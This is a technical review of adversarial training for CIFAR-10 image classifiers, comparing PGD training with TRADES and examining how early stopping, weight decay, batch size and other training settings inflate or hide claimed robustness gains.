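# Undertuned baselines in adversarial training and the strength of well-tuned PGD training

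## Adversarial training, its baselines and what a fair comparison requires

An image classifier assigns a label to a picture based on its pixel values. The best classifiers are neural networks, but a very small change to the pixels can make them return the wrong label. A change chosen for that purpose is an adversarial perturbation, and the altered picture, which usually looks the same to a person, is an adversarial example. Adversarial training, the standard defence, computes adversarial examples against the current network throughout training and teaches the network to label them correctly. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gave the method its usual form, and many later papers have claimed to improve on it. Testing such a claim requires a well-tuned baseline, and *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice,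 Wong and Kolter, 2020) found that the usual baseline was undertuned.

### Perturbations and robust accuracy

Write $x$ for an image, as a list of pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, $y$ for its correct label, and $f$ for the classifier, which returns one score per class. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, call a perturbation $\delta$ successful if it belongs to an agreed set $\Delta$ and the highest-scoring class of $f(x+\delta)$ is not $y$. The set used almost everywhere in this literature is the $\ell_\infty$ ball,

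$$\Delta = \{\delta : \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon\},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10, the usual test bed, the budget is 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may move every value in the picture by up to 8 levels, all at once. The attacker also knows the network completely, weights included.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation in $\Delta$. Nobody can compute this exactly for a network of useful size, so researchers run an attack and measure the share of images that the network still classifies correctly. An attack may miss a perturbation that would cause an error, so the measured share is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a weak attack overstates it. A reported robust accuracy therefore means little without the name of the attack.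 Clean accuracy is the accuracy on unaltered images.

### The min-max objective and PGD

PGD adversarial training (PGD-AT) tries to solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of labelled images (in practice, the training set), $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that distribution, and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The inner maximisation is an attack on one image, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked images.

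Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates the inner maximum. It begins at a random point $\delta^{(0)}$ in $\Delta$ and repeats, for $K$ steps,

$$\delta^{(k+1)} = \operatorname{proj}_\Delta\Big(\delta^{(k)} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\,\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta^{(k)}),y)\big)\Big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_\delta \ell$ gives the direction in which changing each pixel value raises the loss. The sign function keeps only this direction, so every value moves by the same step size $\alpha$. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, moving all the pixels by this amount uses no more of the budget than moving one. The projection $\operatorname{proj}_\Delta$ then clips each entry of $\delta$ to the range from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$. With the common choice of ten steps of 2/255, a pixel value can cross the whole allowed range, from 8 levels below the original to 8 above.

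After the last PGD step, training holds the perturbation fixed and updates $\theta$ using the gradient of the loss at $x+\delta^{(K)}$. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and the inner maximum is exact. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that neither condition holds for these networks, but they relied on seeing the adversarial training loss fall steadily anyway. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around single images. The final losses were tightly clustered, so they conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would do little better.

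Their CIFAR-10 network, trained with seven steps of 2 levels each at a budget of 8 levels, had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. The same network's robust accuracy was 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven PGD steps and 45.8% under twenty.

### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, started from a decomposition. A network can fail on an image under attack because it already misclassifies the clean image, or because it classifies the clean image correctly but the image lies so near a decision boundary that a permitted perturbation carries it across. Robust error is the sum of the two rates. Their method, TRADES, gives each a differentiable stand-in:

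$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TRADES}} = \ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big) + \beta\,\max_{\delta\in\Delta} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,f_\theta(x)\big).$$

The first term is the clean loss. In the second, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between the network's predicted probability distributions for the perturbed and the clean image. The weight $\beta$ ($1/\lambda$ in the original paper) sets how strongly the loss penalises that difference. PGD again finds the maximising $\delta$, but it starts from a very small Gaussian perturbation because the two predictions coincide at $\delta=0$ and the gradient vanishes there.

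Raising $\beta$ improves robustness but lowers clean accuracy. On a ResNet-18, going from $\beta=1$ to $\beta=5$ raised robust accuracy under a twenty-step PGD attack from 44.68% to 50.64% and cut clean accuracy from 87.01% to 81.72%. Zhang and colleagues used $\beta=1$ or $\beta=6$ in their main experiments. A comparison that reports only one of the two accuracies can hide this trade-off.

### The usual data, networks and attacks

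CIFAR-10 consists of small colour photographs, 32 pixels by 32, in ten classes such as ships and frogs, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Most of the experiments use residual networks, in which shortcuts add the input of each block of layers to the block's output. ResNet-18 has 18 layers and takes less compute to train than the Wide ResNets, which have more channels per layer. The name of a Wide ResNet gives its depth and width, so WRN-28-10 has 28 layers and ten times the basic width. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) reports 36 million parameters for WRN-28-10 and 267 million for WRN-70-16, its largest model. Larger networks tend to be more robust, so a fair comparison uses the same architecture for every method.

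Researchers use PGD-10, the ten-step attack, both to make training examples and as a quick test. The name doesn't specify the step size or the number of restarts. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) uses steps of 2/255 and runs the attack once per image in training, but with five random restarts per image in testing.

PGD can also fail badly, which Croce and Hein (2020) blamed on its fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. If a network is extremely confident, the gradient of that loss becomes so small that computer arithmetic rounds it to zero, and the attack has no gradient to follow. Multiplying all the network's scores by a large constant produces this effect without changing any classification. This kind of failure is called gradient masking.

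Their remedy, AutoAttack (AA), runs four attacks with fixed settings:

1. Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, which starts with a step of $2\varepsilon$ and halves it when progress stalls.
2. Auto-PGD on a loss that divides the margin between two classes by a spread among the top scores, so that rescaling the scores has no effect. This attack aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, again for nine target classes.
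4. Square Attack, a random search of 5,000 queries that needs no gradients at all.

AutoAttack counts an image as robustly classified only if it withstands all four attacks in the ensemble. One network kept 79.67% accuracy under the first attack alone and 40.22% under the ensemble. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one of 49 published deterministic models, and the drop exceeded 10 points for 13 of them. Even the PGD-AT network of Mądry and colleagues, which does not mask its gradients, fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. Because changing the attack alone can shift the score by several points, scores under PGD-10 and AutoAttack are not directly comparable.

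RobustBench, the public leaderboard of Croce and colleagues, adopted AutoAttack as its standard test. It excludes randomised networks and some other designs on which the attack is unreliable, and it marks models trained on extra data. *VanillaBench* (2026) still describes RobustBench as the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness. The leaderboard standardises only the test, so submitters choose how to train their models.

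### Training settings

Training settings are the choices that every training run needs but that are not part of the idea behind a method. Most concern the optimiser, which is nearly always stochastic gradient descent with momentum and updates the weights after each small batch of images. The batch size is the number of images per update, commonly 128. The learning rate scales each update. A typical schedule starts the rate at 0.1 and divides it by ten at chosen epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training set. Some schedules lower the rate smoothly instead. Warm-up gradually raises the learning rate, or the perturbation budget used in training, from zero over the first epochs.

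Weight decay adds a small multiple of each weight to that weight's gradient, so every update pulls the weights towards zero. The multiple is usually 1e-4, 2e-4 or 5e-4. It looks like a detail, and authors often keep the value in the code they started with.

Label smoothing lowers the training target for the correct class from probability 1 by spreading a fraction, say 0.1, over the classes. Because this lowers the model's confidence, it can cause gradient masking, and Pang and colleagues advise careful testing wherever label smoothing is used. The activation function is the non-linear step between layers. The default is ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and Softplus and SiLU are smoother alternatives.

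Early stopping means keeping the checkpoint (the saved weights) with the best robust accuracy on held-out data, and not simply the last one. The held-out images should be separate from the test set, since choosing the best of many checkpoints by their test scores inflates the score of the one chosen. Gowal and colleagues used 1,024 separate images and a forty-step PGD attack for this purpose. Weight averaging keeps a second copy $\theta'$ of the weights, updates it after each step by

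$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta,$$

and uses $\theta'$ for testing. With $\tau=0.995$ the copy averages over roughly the last 200 steps.

The least visible setting is whether batch normalisation runs in train or eval mode while the attack crafts its perturbations. Batch normalisation rescales the values inside the network using a mean and a variance. In train mode, it computes these from the current batch and also uses them to update running averages, which the network will use at test time. In eval mode, it uses the running averages without updating them. If PGD runs in train mode, the running averages therefore include statistics from the partly perturbed inputs at every intermediate step.

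Two respectable recipes can differ widely, as the implementation details collected by Pang and colleagues show. The TRADES code dropped the learning rate at epoch 75 and stopped at epoch 76, with weight decay 2e-4, a Gaussian start for the attack and eval mode. Rice and colleagues ran PGD-AT for 200 epochs with drops at 100 and 150, with weight decay 5e-4, a uniform random start and train mode. Even the perturbation budget can differ slightly, since Zhang and colleagues set it to 0.031, a little under 8/255. The difference between two published scores therefore reflects all of these settings as well as the loss functions.

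### The tuning gap

Let $R(m, s)$ be the robust accuracy of method $m$ trained with settings $s$, under one named attack. A paper reports its new method with settings $s_{\text{new}}$ and a baseline with settings $s_{\text{used}}$. If $s_{\text{best}}$ are the best settings for the baseline, then

$$\underbrace{R(\text{new}, s_{\text{new}}) - R(\text{base}, s_{\text{used}})}_{\text{reported gain}} = \big[R(\text{new}, s_{\text{new}}) - R(\text{base}, s_{\text{best}})\big] + \big[R(\text{base}, s_{\text{best}}) - R(\text{base}, s_{\text{used}})\big].$$

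The second bracket is the tuning gap. It is the accuracy the baseline loses through poorly chosen settings, and it does not depend on the new idea.

In an invented example, a new method scores 54% under AutoAttack and the PGD-AT baseline in the same paper scores 50%, a reported gain of 4 points. Retraining the baseline with better weight decay and early stopping raises its score to 53%. The gain over a well-tuned baseline is then 1 point, and the tuning gap is 3 points. If the retrained baseline had reached 55%, the new method would have been 1 point worse than the baseline.

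In practice, nobody knows $s_{\text{best}}$. Researchers know only the best settings they found within a tuning budget, which is the number of configurations tried or the compute spent. A longer search might find better settings, so, noise aside, a measured tuning gap is more likely to be too small than too large. Budgets are tight because adversarial training typically takes more than ten times as much compute as ordinary training, according to Zhang and colleagues. That is about what one would expect when each update first needs ten gradient steps on the images.

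The new method may also be undertuned, in which case the first bracket understates its advantage. A study that re-tunes only the baseline is unfair to the new method. One remedy is a matched comparison, which uses the same settings, architecture, data and attack for both methods. This removes accidental differences, but a weight decay that suits one loss may not suit another. Tuning each method separately with an equal budget is fairer still, but takes more compute.

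Small differences in robust accuracy should also be compared with the sampling error. If a network has robust accuracy $p$ on $n$ test images, the standard error of the score is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is 0.5 percentage points for $p$ near 50% and $n=10{,}000$. Two networks tested on the same images share much of this error, because hard images are hard for both. The standard error of their difference depends on the number of images that exactly one of them classifies correctly under attack. If there are 1,000 such images, it is about 0.3 points.

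Results also vary between training runs because the starting weights and the order of the images are random. Gowal and colleagues trained the same WRN-28-10 ten times with PGD-AT and obtained a robust accuracy of 50.80 ± 0.23% under their combination of AutoAttack and a further attack. With variation of this size, a single pair of runs would be enough to detect the 3-point tuning gap in the invented example, but detecting the new method's 1-point gain would take several.

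## Early stopping and the gains claimed up to 2020

Rice and colleagues found that PGD-AT could reach about the same score as TRADES if training stopped earlier. Judging by published scores at the start of 2020, adversarial training seemed to have improved a great deal since 2017. Mądry and colleagues had reported 45.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for PGD-AT under a twenty-step PGD attack, and Zhang and colleagues had reported 56.6% for TRADES, also under twenty steps. The networks and attacks were not identical, but the gap of almost 11 points was too large to be noise, and researchers usually credited it to the new loss function in TRADES.

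### Robust overfitting

In ordinary training, test error tends to keep falling or level off with more epochs, so practitioners train for as long as they can and keep the last weights. In adversarial training, robust error on the test images falls sharply after the first learning-rate drop and then climbs, while robust error on the training images keeps falling. Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting.

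A training log in *robust overfitting*, the code repository for their paper, records one such run. The network is a pre-activation ResNet-18, which applies normalisation and the activation function before each convolution instead of after it. The learning rate drops from 0.1 to 0.01 at epoch 60, and the attack is PGD-10.

| Accuracy (%) | Epoch 59 | Epoch 60 | Epoch 64 | Epoch 109 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
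| Robust, training images | 46.0 | 52.3 | 56.3 | 63.9 |
| Robust, test images | 47.2 | 51.7 | 52.6 | 48.1 |
| Clean, test images | 73.4 | 79.8 | 81.1 | 83.3 |

By epoch 109 the network had lost most of its gain from the drop. Its clean accuracy was still rising, so anyone watching only clean accuracy and training loss would have seen nothing wrong.

In their main run, Rice and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet of width 10 for 200 epochs. Under PGD-10 with steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, its robust error (100% minus robust accuracy) rose from 43.2% at the best checkpoint to 51.4% averaged over the last five epochs. Clean error fell slightly, from 13.9% to 13.4%.

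A difference of 8.2 points is large even compared with the effect of network size. Doubling the width of the Wide ResNet to 20 lowered its final robust error only to 48.8%. The much smaller pre-activation ResNet-18 reached 46.7% at its best checkpoint, a lower error than either Wide ResNet had at the end of training.

The same thing happened on other datasets. The gap between the best and final robust error was 6.6 points on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and 6.7 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. On ImageNet, a far larger photograph collection, it was 22.8 points at a budget of 4/255. The ImageNet figure overstates what early stopping would have gained in practice, because Rice and colleagues started from a published network that was only 3.7 points short of the best checkpoint. Its robust error was 66.4%, and further training lowered this to 62.7% before raising it to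 85.5%.

### TRADES stopped early and PGD-AT did not

Zhang and colleagues' paper describes training TRADES for 100 epochs, with learning-rate drops at epochs 75 and 90, but their published code stops one epoch after the first drop. When Rice and colleagues ran all 100 epochs, the checkpoint just after the first drop was the best of the run. The usual PGD-AT schedule continues for 100 epochs after its first drop. The TRADES score therefore came from a network near its peak robustness, while a PGD-AT network trained to the end had already lost much of its robustness.

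To compare the two methods fairly, Rice and colleagues picked the best checkpoint of PGD-AT and also trained TRADES to the end of a 200-epoch schedule. They tested the networks with the twenty-step PGD attack from the TRADES code and with their own PGD-10. PGD-10 was slightly stronger despite taking fewer steps, raising the robust error of both early-stopped networks by 0.9 points.

| Robust error on CIFAR-10 (%) | TRADES's twenty-step attack | PGD-10 of Rice and colleagues |
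|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT, best checkpoint | 42.3 | 43.2 |
| PGD-AT, end of training | – | 51.4 |
| TRADES, published result | 43.4 | – |
| TRADES rerun, best checkpoint | 44.1 | 45.0 |
| TRADES rerun, end of training | – | 50.6 |

Two comparisons in the paper mix these columns. The introduction compares 43.2% for PGD-AT with 43.4% for TRADES as if both came from the same attack, but the PGD-AT figure under TRADES's own attack is 42.3%. The paper also says TRADES went from 44.1% error at its best checkpoint to 50.6% at the end. The evaluation log in *robust overfitting* gives a final robust accuracy of 49.40% under PGD-10, which is an error of 50.6%, so the matching error for the best checkpoint is 45.0%. Overtraining therefore raised TRADES's robust error by 5.6 points, not 6.5.

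The PGD-10 column is enough to work out the tuning gap. Suppose a paper compares TRADES at its best checkpoint with PGD-AT at the end of training. In robust accuracy, the comparison is 55.0% against 48.6%, and it splits into

$$\underbrace{55.0-48.6}_{6.4} = \underbrace{(55.0-56.8)}_{-1.8} + \underbrace{(56.8-48.6)}_{8.2}.$$

The apparent gain of 6.4 points is smaller than the 8.2 points that PGD-AT lost by training too long. TRADES is 1.8 points behind early-stopped PGD-AT, but leads by 0.8 points if both methods train to the end. At the best checkpoints, PGD-AT also had lower clean error, at 13.9% against 15.9% for TRADES.

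The 1.8-point lead is weak evidence for PGD-AT, because each figure comes from a single run and the rerun of TRADES was 0.7 points worse than the published network under the same attack. Against the published network, PGD-AT leads by only 1.1 points. The two TRADES checkpoints also seem to come from different schedules, since the best one is logged at epoch 76 and the final one after epoch 200. Rice and colleagues note that the longer schedule gave TRADES a slightly better best checkpoint, so 45.0% may slightly understate how robust TRADES is.

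The architecture is uncertain too. Rice and colleagues report using a WRN-28-10 and say that TRADES used the same one, but Zhang and colleagues' code trains a WRN-34-10. The SVHN script in *robust overfitting* also builds its Wide ResNet with depth 34, so the "28" may be a mistake in the paper. If 28 is correct, PGD-AT matched TRADES with a somewhat smaller network, which would make the result more impressive.

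Both attacks in the table are also fairly weak by later standards. Zhang and colleagues report that their published network has 56.61% accuracy under the twenty-step attack, 56.43% under 1,000 steps, and 53.08% under AutoAttack. Adding 980 steps barely changed the accuracy, but switching to AutoAttack lowered it by 3.5 points, about twice PGD-AT's lead. That lead might therefore not hold under AutoAttack, so it is safer to conclude that early-stopped PGD-AT roughly matched TRADES.

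### The claim about other methods

Rice and colleagues claimed much more than this. According to their abstract, early stopping can match the gains of "virtually all recent algorithmic improvements" on adversarial training. In the description of their code in *robust overfitting*, "virtually all" becomes "all". The paper cites four works for the claim:

- TRADES.
- Logit pairing, which penalises differences between the network's scores for paired images, such as a clean image and its perturbed copy. The citation is to Mosbach and colleagues (2018).
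- Feature denoising, by Xie and colleagues (2019), which adds blocks to the network that smooth its internal values.
- ME-Net, by Yang and colleagues (2019), which deletes random pixels from each image and reconstructs them by matrix estimation.

Of these, Rice and colleagues reran only TRADES. They give no figures for the other three, either from new runs or from the original papers. Their citation for logit pairing is also odd, because it is to Mosbach and colleagues' *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. As the title suggests, the gains from logit pairing were already in doubt for a reason unrelated to stopping time. The direct evidence for "virtually all" is therefore a comparison with one method, although it was the most prominent one.

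Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on the networks that Rice and colleagues released. According to an April 2020 note in *robust overfitting*, PGD-AT with early stopping ranked fifth among all the defences on the CIFAR-10 list and first among those that used no extra data. This is better evidence for the general claim than the paper's own experiments, since it covers many methods and uses a stronger attack. But the comparison was not matched, because the released networks included a Wide ResNet of width 20, twice the width that TRADES used, and the other entries kept their original settings.

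Rice and colleagues also used the pre-activation ResNet-18 to test whether other remedies for overfitting could replace early stopping. They tried a range of strengths for cutout, which hides a square patch of each training image, and mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels.

| Robust error under PGD-10 (%) | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping alone | 46.7 | – |
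| Cutout | 46.7 | 48.8 |
| Mixup | 46.3 | 49.1 |
| Extra unlabelled images | 40.2 | 47.1 |

These results show that the stopping time can make a method look better than it is. The run in the log above, with the same kind of network, ended at a robust error of 51.9%. Compared with that run, cutout at the end of training appears to lower robust error by about 3 points. At the best checkpoints, cutout gives no improvement, and mixup's improvement of 0.4 points is within the noise for single runs. Any method that slows overfitting will appear to raise robust accuracy when compared with a baseline trained to the end.

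Extra data improved results beyond what early stopping achieved alone. When Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier, the best checkpoint improved by 6.5 points. The robust error still fluctuated across a range of almost 10 points late in training, so early stopping remained necessary, and each epoch took twice the compute. Still, a gain this large shows that early stopping could explain only part of the progress up to 2020, namely some of what researchers had credited to new training algorithms.

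### Checkpoints chosen on the test set

The headline figures are flawed too, because the training code measures robust accuracy on the test images after every epoch and saves the weights if the score is a new best. The 43.2% robust error for PGD-AT is therefore the lowest of up to 200 test results, which makes the method look somewhat more robust than it is. Rice and colleagues made the same criticism of TRADES, saying its published result relied on the best test performance of an earlier checkpoint.

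To measure the effect of choosing a checkpoint on the test set, they held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images, trained on the remaining 49,000, and chose the checkpoint with the lowest robust error on the held-out images. Its robust error on the test set was 46.9%, 0.2 points higher than the 46.7% of the checkpoint that did best on the test set.

That is a surprisingly small loss for such a small validation set. With 1,000 images and a robust accuracy near 53%, the standard error of each validation score is about 1.6 points, too large to rank neighbouring checkpoints reliably. This matters little because the peak is fairly flat. In the log above, robust accuracy on the test set stayed between 51.6% and 52.6% for the first eight epochs after the drop, and a checkpoint picked at random from those eight would on average score only 0.4 points below the best of them. The validation set is only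 needed to rule out checkpoints from before the drop or long after it, which are several points worse.

Rice and colleagues ran this check only on the pre-activation ResNet-18, not on the Wide ResNets in the comparison with TRADES. The bias there is probably similar, since the test set and the number of candidates are the same. A bias of a few tenths of a point would hardly change the 8.2 points that PGD-AT lost by training to the end. It matters more for the 1.1-point lead over the published TRADES network, which is another reason to call the two methods equal.

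### Settings that the comparison left open

Rice and colleagues did not claim to have found the best values for training settings other than early stopping, but they did try several learning-rate schedules on the pre-activation ResNet-18. Schedules that lowered the rate gradually also led to robust overfitting, and their best checkpoints were worse than those from a single sharp drop. Lowering the rate from 0.1 to 0.006 instead of 0.01 reduced the best robust error from 46.7% to 46.0%, while starting at 0.5 raised it to 51.0%. These are again best test scores from single runs, but they suggest that even the early-stopped baseline could still be improved somewhat.

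Rice and colleagues changed only the learning-rate schedule in the TRADES code, so the two methods also still differed in weight decay. TRADES came out ahead again in later comparisons with matched settings.

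## How basic training settings change PGD training

Weight decay can matter nearly as much as the stopping time. In published results, the PGD-AT networks of Rice and colleagues were much more robust, even without early stopping, than the one Mądry and colleagues had trained in 2017. This led Pang and colleagues to suspect that the training settings explained the difference.

Pang and colleagues collected the settings of 21 adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10 from papers and published code. Training lasted 30 to 300 epochs, with batch sizes from 32 to 256 and initial learning rates from 0.01 to 0.3. Four methods, including an earlier one by Pang, used a weight decay of 1e-4. Nine used 2e-4, probably following Mądry and colleagues, and eight used 5e-4. Only TRADES and the method of Rice and colleagues stopped training early.

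Differences in training settings between papers are harmless if each paper trains its baseline with the same settings as its new method, but not if it copies the baseline's score from elsewhere.

### One change at a time

Pang and colleagues then measured the effect of each setting. Their default was PGD-AT on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and no extra data. They trained with stochastic gradient descent with momentum, a batch size of 128, weight decay 5e-4, ReLU, no label smoothing and batch normalisation in train mode. Training ran for 110 epochs, with the learning rate falling from 0.1 to 0.01 at epoch 100 and to 0.001 at epoch 105. Most of these settings come from Rice and colleagues, but the run ends only ten epochs after the first learning-rate drop, which leaves little time for robust overfitting.

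They changed one setting at a time from this default, retrained the network, and reported results for the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy. The default ResNet-18 had 82.52% clean accuracy, 53.58% accuracy under PGD-10 and 48.51% under AutoAttack. The default WRN-34-10 had 86.07%, 56.60% and 52.19% on the same three measures.

Changing one setting at a time takes few runs and makes it easy to see which change caused which difference, but it cannot show whether the best value of one setting depends on the value of another.

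### Weight decay

Pang and colleagues trained two Wide ResNets with each of the three common values of weight decay.

| Network and weight decay | Clean (%) | PGD-10 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10, 1e-4 | 85.87 | 49.45 | 46.43 |
| WRN-34-10, 2e-4 | 86.14 | 52.08 | 48.72 |
| WRN-34-10, 5e-4 | 86.07 | 56.60 | 52.19 |
| WRN-34-20, 1e-4 | 86.21 | 49.74 | 47.58 |
| WRN-34-20, 2e-4 | 86.73 | 51.39 | 49.03 |
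| WRN-34-20, 5e-4 | 86.97 | 57.57 | 53.26 |

On WRN-34-10, reducing weight decay from 5e-4 to 1e-4 lowers robust accuracy by 7.2 points under PGD-10 and 5.8 under AutoAttack. The abstract's figure of "more than 7%" is the PGD-10 result. The more common mistake was probably to use 2e-4, which lowers accuracy under AutoAttack by 3.5 points.

That gap is large by the standards of the time. Pang and colleagues list four earlier defences from the top of the AutoAttack leaderboard that used no extra data and a budget of 8/255, and all four score between 52.84% and 53.74%. Changing the weight decay, which most authors would not have thought worth mentioning, moves PGD-AT by almost four times that spread. The change also outweighs doubling the network's width. WRN-34-10 at 5e-4 scores 3.2 points higher under AutoAttack than WRN-34-20 at 2e-4.

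Rice and colleagues had also varied weight decay, but in factors of ten from 5e-4 upwards. They did not test 1e-4 or 2e-4, the values that more than half of the surveyed methods used.

Pang and colleagues give two explanations for the effect. The first is overfitting. With a smaller weight decay, the network learns faster early in training, but its robust accuracy on the test images also peaks and declines earlier. They report the best checkpoint of each run, so the decline after the peak cannot explain much of the results in the table. For the two smaller weight decays, they also lowered the learning rate at epochs 40 and 45, just before overfitting began. These networks reached the same clean accuracy as with a weight decay of 5e-4 but were still less robust, so earlier overfitting does not fully explain the effect.

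The second is that weight decay enlarges margins, the distances from images to the decision boundary. Pang and colleagues moved images along two directions, the one found by PGD-10 and a random one, and marked where the network still gave the correct label. The correct region was larger at a weight decay of 5e-4. This fits the accuracy figures but does not show why weight decay has the effect. The mechanism is probably less direct than smaller weights making the scores change more slowly with the input, because batch normalisation cancels the scale of the weights in most layers.

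Margins explain why clean accuracy doesn't reveal a loss of robustness. A training setting can move the decision boundary close enough to thousands of images for an attack to succeed, without changing the network's label for any of the clean images. For WRN-34-10, the clean accuracies at the three values of weight decay differ by less than 0.3 points, which is below the standard error of a single score on 10,000 images. Pang and colleagues found that the three values also led to similar clean accuracy in ordinary training. Anyone who chose weight decay by clean accuracy, or copied it from code for ordinary training, would have had no reason to prefer 5e-4.

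### The other settings

The next table shows the change in WRN-34-10's accuracy, in percentage points, when its training settings differ from the default. Ranges cover several variants of the same change.

| Change from the default | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, initial rate 0.0001 | −5.4 | −6.3 | −6.4 |
| Weight decay 1e-4 | −0.2 | −7.2 | −5.8 |
| Adam, initial rate 0.0001 | −5.1 | −4.1 | −5.7 |
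| Batch size 512, rate still 0.1 | +0.2 | −6.4 | – |
| Batch size 512, rate scaled to 0.4 | +0.4 | −1.1 | – |
| Weaker training attack | +2.2 to +2.7 | −0.2 to −1.1 | −2.0 to −2.8 |
| Label smoothing 0.2 | 0.0 | +0.7 | +0.8 |
| Softplus instead of ReLU | +0.5 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Other variants of gradient descent with momentum | +0.6 to +0.7 | −0.3 to −0.5 | −0.3 to −0.5 |
| Warm-up of learning rate or budget | +0.3 to +0.7 | 0.0 to −1.0 | −0.1 to −0.5 |
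| Eval-mode batch normalisation | +1.3 | −0.6 | −0.3 |

Each figure compares two single runs. The ten runs that Gowal and colleagues trained had a standard deviation of about 0.23 points. If the runs here vary as much, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of about 0.33 points, so a half-point difference is weak evidence by itself.

**Optimiser.** Adam and AdamW, which adapt the step size for each weight separately, both did badly in tests by Pang and colleagues. But the comparison was itself unequally tuned. Each was tried with only one initial learning rate, on a schedule designed for gradient descent with momentum, while momentum ran at 0.1, the rate the field had used for years. The results show that swapping the optimiser without re-tuning hurts performance, but leave open how well a tuned Adam would do.

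**Batch size.** Larger batches greatly reduce robustness if the learning rate stays at 0.1. Scaling the rate in proportion to the batch size recovers most of the loss. At a batch size of 256, PGD-10 accuracy on WRN-34-10 is 52.90% with a rate of 0.1 and 56.09% with a rate of 0.2. Four of the surveyed methods combined a batch size of 256 with a rate of 0.1, so they may have lost some robustness. Clean accuracy again doesn't reveal the loss, since it rises slightly at the larger batch sizes.

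Batch size may affect robustness partly by changing the effective weight decay, though Pang and colleagues did not test this. Each update shrinks the weights by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay. A batch size of 512 means a quarter as many updates per epoch as 128, so at an unchanged learning rate the weights shrink a quarter as much per epoch, as if weight decay were 1.25e-4 instead of 5e-4. The measured PGD-10 accuracy, 50.17%, lies between the results for 1e-4 and 2e-4 in the weight-decay table. By the same reasoning, a batch size of 256 corresponds to 2.5e-4, and its 52.90% lies between the results for 2e-4 and 5e-4. Scaling the learning rate with batch size restores the shrinkage, which would explain why it restores the robustness. However, shrinkage cannot be the only factor, because batches of 64 lost about 2 points with or without scaling.

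**Weaker training attacks.** Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, proposed stopping the training attack soon after the network misclassifies the image, instead of always running every PGD step. The number of extra steps allowed after the first misclassification grows during training. They argued that the most damaging perturbations push images of different classes into each other's regions and make them too hard to learn. They claimed better clean accuracy with competitive robustness.

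Pang and colleagues tested this idea on PGD-AT with three schedules for raising the tolerance. On ResNet-18, clean accuracy rose by 3.2 to 4.0 points. PGD-10 accuracy fell by less than 1 point, but AutoAttack accuracy fell by 1.9 to 2.6 points. The small PGD-10 drop is weak evidence for the claim, because PGD-10 has the same loss and step size as the attack used in training and is therefore a poor test of a network trained on a weakened version of that attack.

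This does not rule out every use of the idea. The network that Zhang, Xu and colleagues released scored 53.51% under AutoAttack, above the 52.19% of the default PGD-AT on the same architecture. But its clean accuracy was 84.52%, lower than the default's, so this result is not evidence that the method improves clean accuracy without reducing robustness.

**Label smoothing.** Label smoothing of 0.2 raised AutoAttack accuracy by 0.7 points on ResNet-18 and 0.8 on WRN-34-10. Since smoothing can mask gradients, Pang and colleagues ran further attacks on ResNet-18. The gain at 0.2 was 0.6 points under 1,000 PGD steps with ten restarts, 0.3 points under RayS, which uses only the predicted label, and about 0.3 points when PGD used a loss based on the margin between classes. The gain seems real but small, and PGD-10 overstates it at higher smoothing levels. On WRN-34-10, PGD-10 accuracy kept rising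 up to a smoothing of 0.4, while AutoAttack accuracy peaked at 0.2.

**Activation function.** Softplus beat ReLU by 0.7 points on ResNet-18 under PGD-10, and by slightly less on the Wide ResNets under AutoAttack. GELU, also smooth, scored 1.4 points below ReLU, so smoothness alone is not enough to improve robustness. Four of the other functions did so badly at a weight decay of 5e-4 that Pang and colleagues trained them at 5e-5. Low weight decay hurts ReLU networks considerably, so these four functions' scores, from 49.12% to 52.08%, are weak evidence about the functions themselves.

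Crafting the training perturbations with batch normalisation in eval mode raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points on all six architectures that Pang and colleagues tried. AutoAttack accuracy changed by −0.3 to +0.2 points. The clean gain is convincing, even from single runs, because it appeared on every architecture.

**Warm-up.** Warming up the learning rate or the perturbation budget over 10, 15 or 20 epochs made almost no difference. All twelve warm-up runs on the two networks scored slightly below the default under AutoAttack. This is only weak evidence of mild harm, because the six runs on each network are compared with the same default run. If that run scored a little high by chance, all six would look worse.

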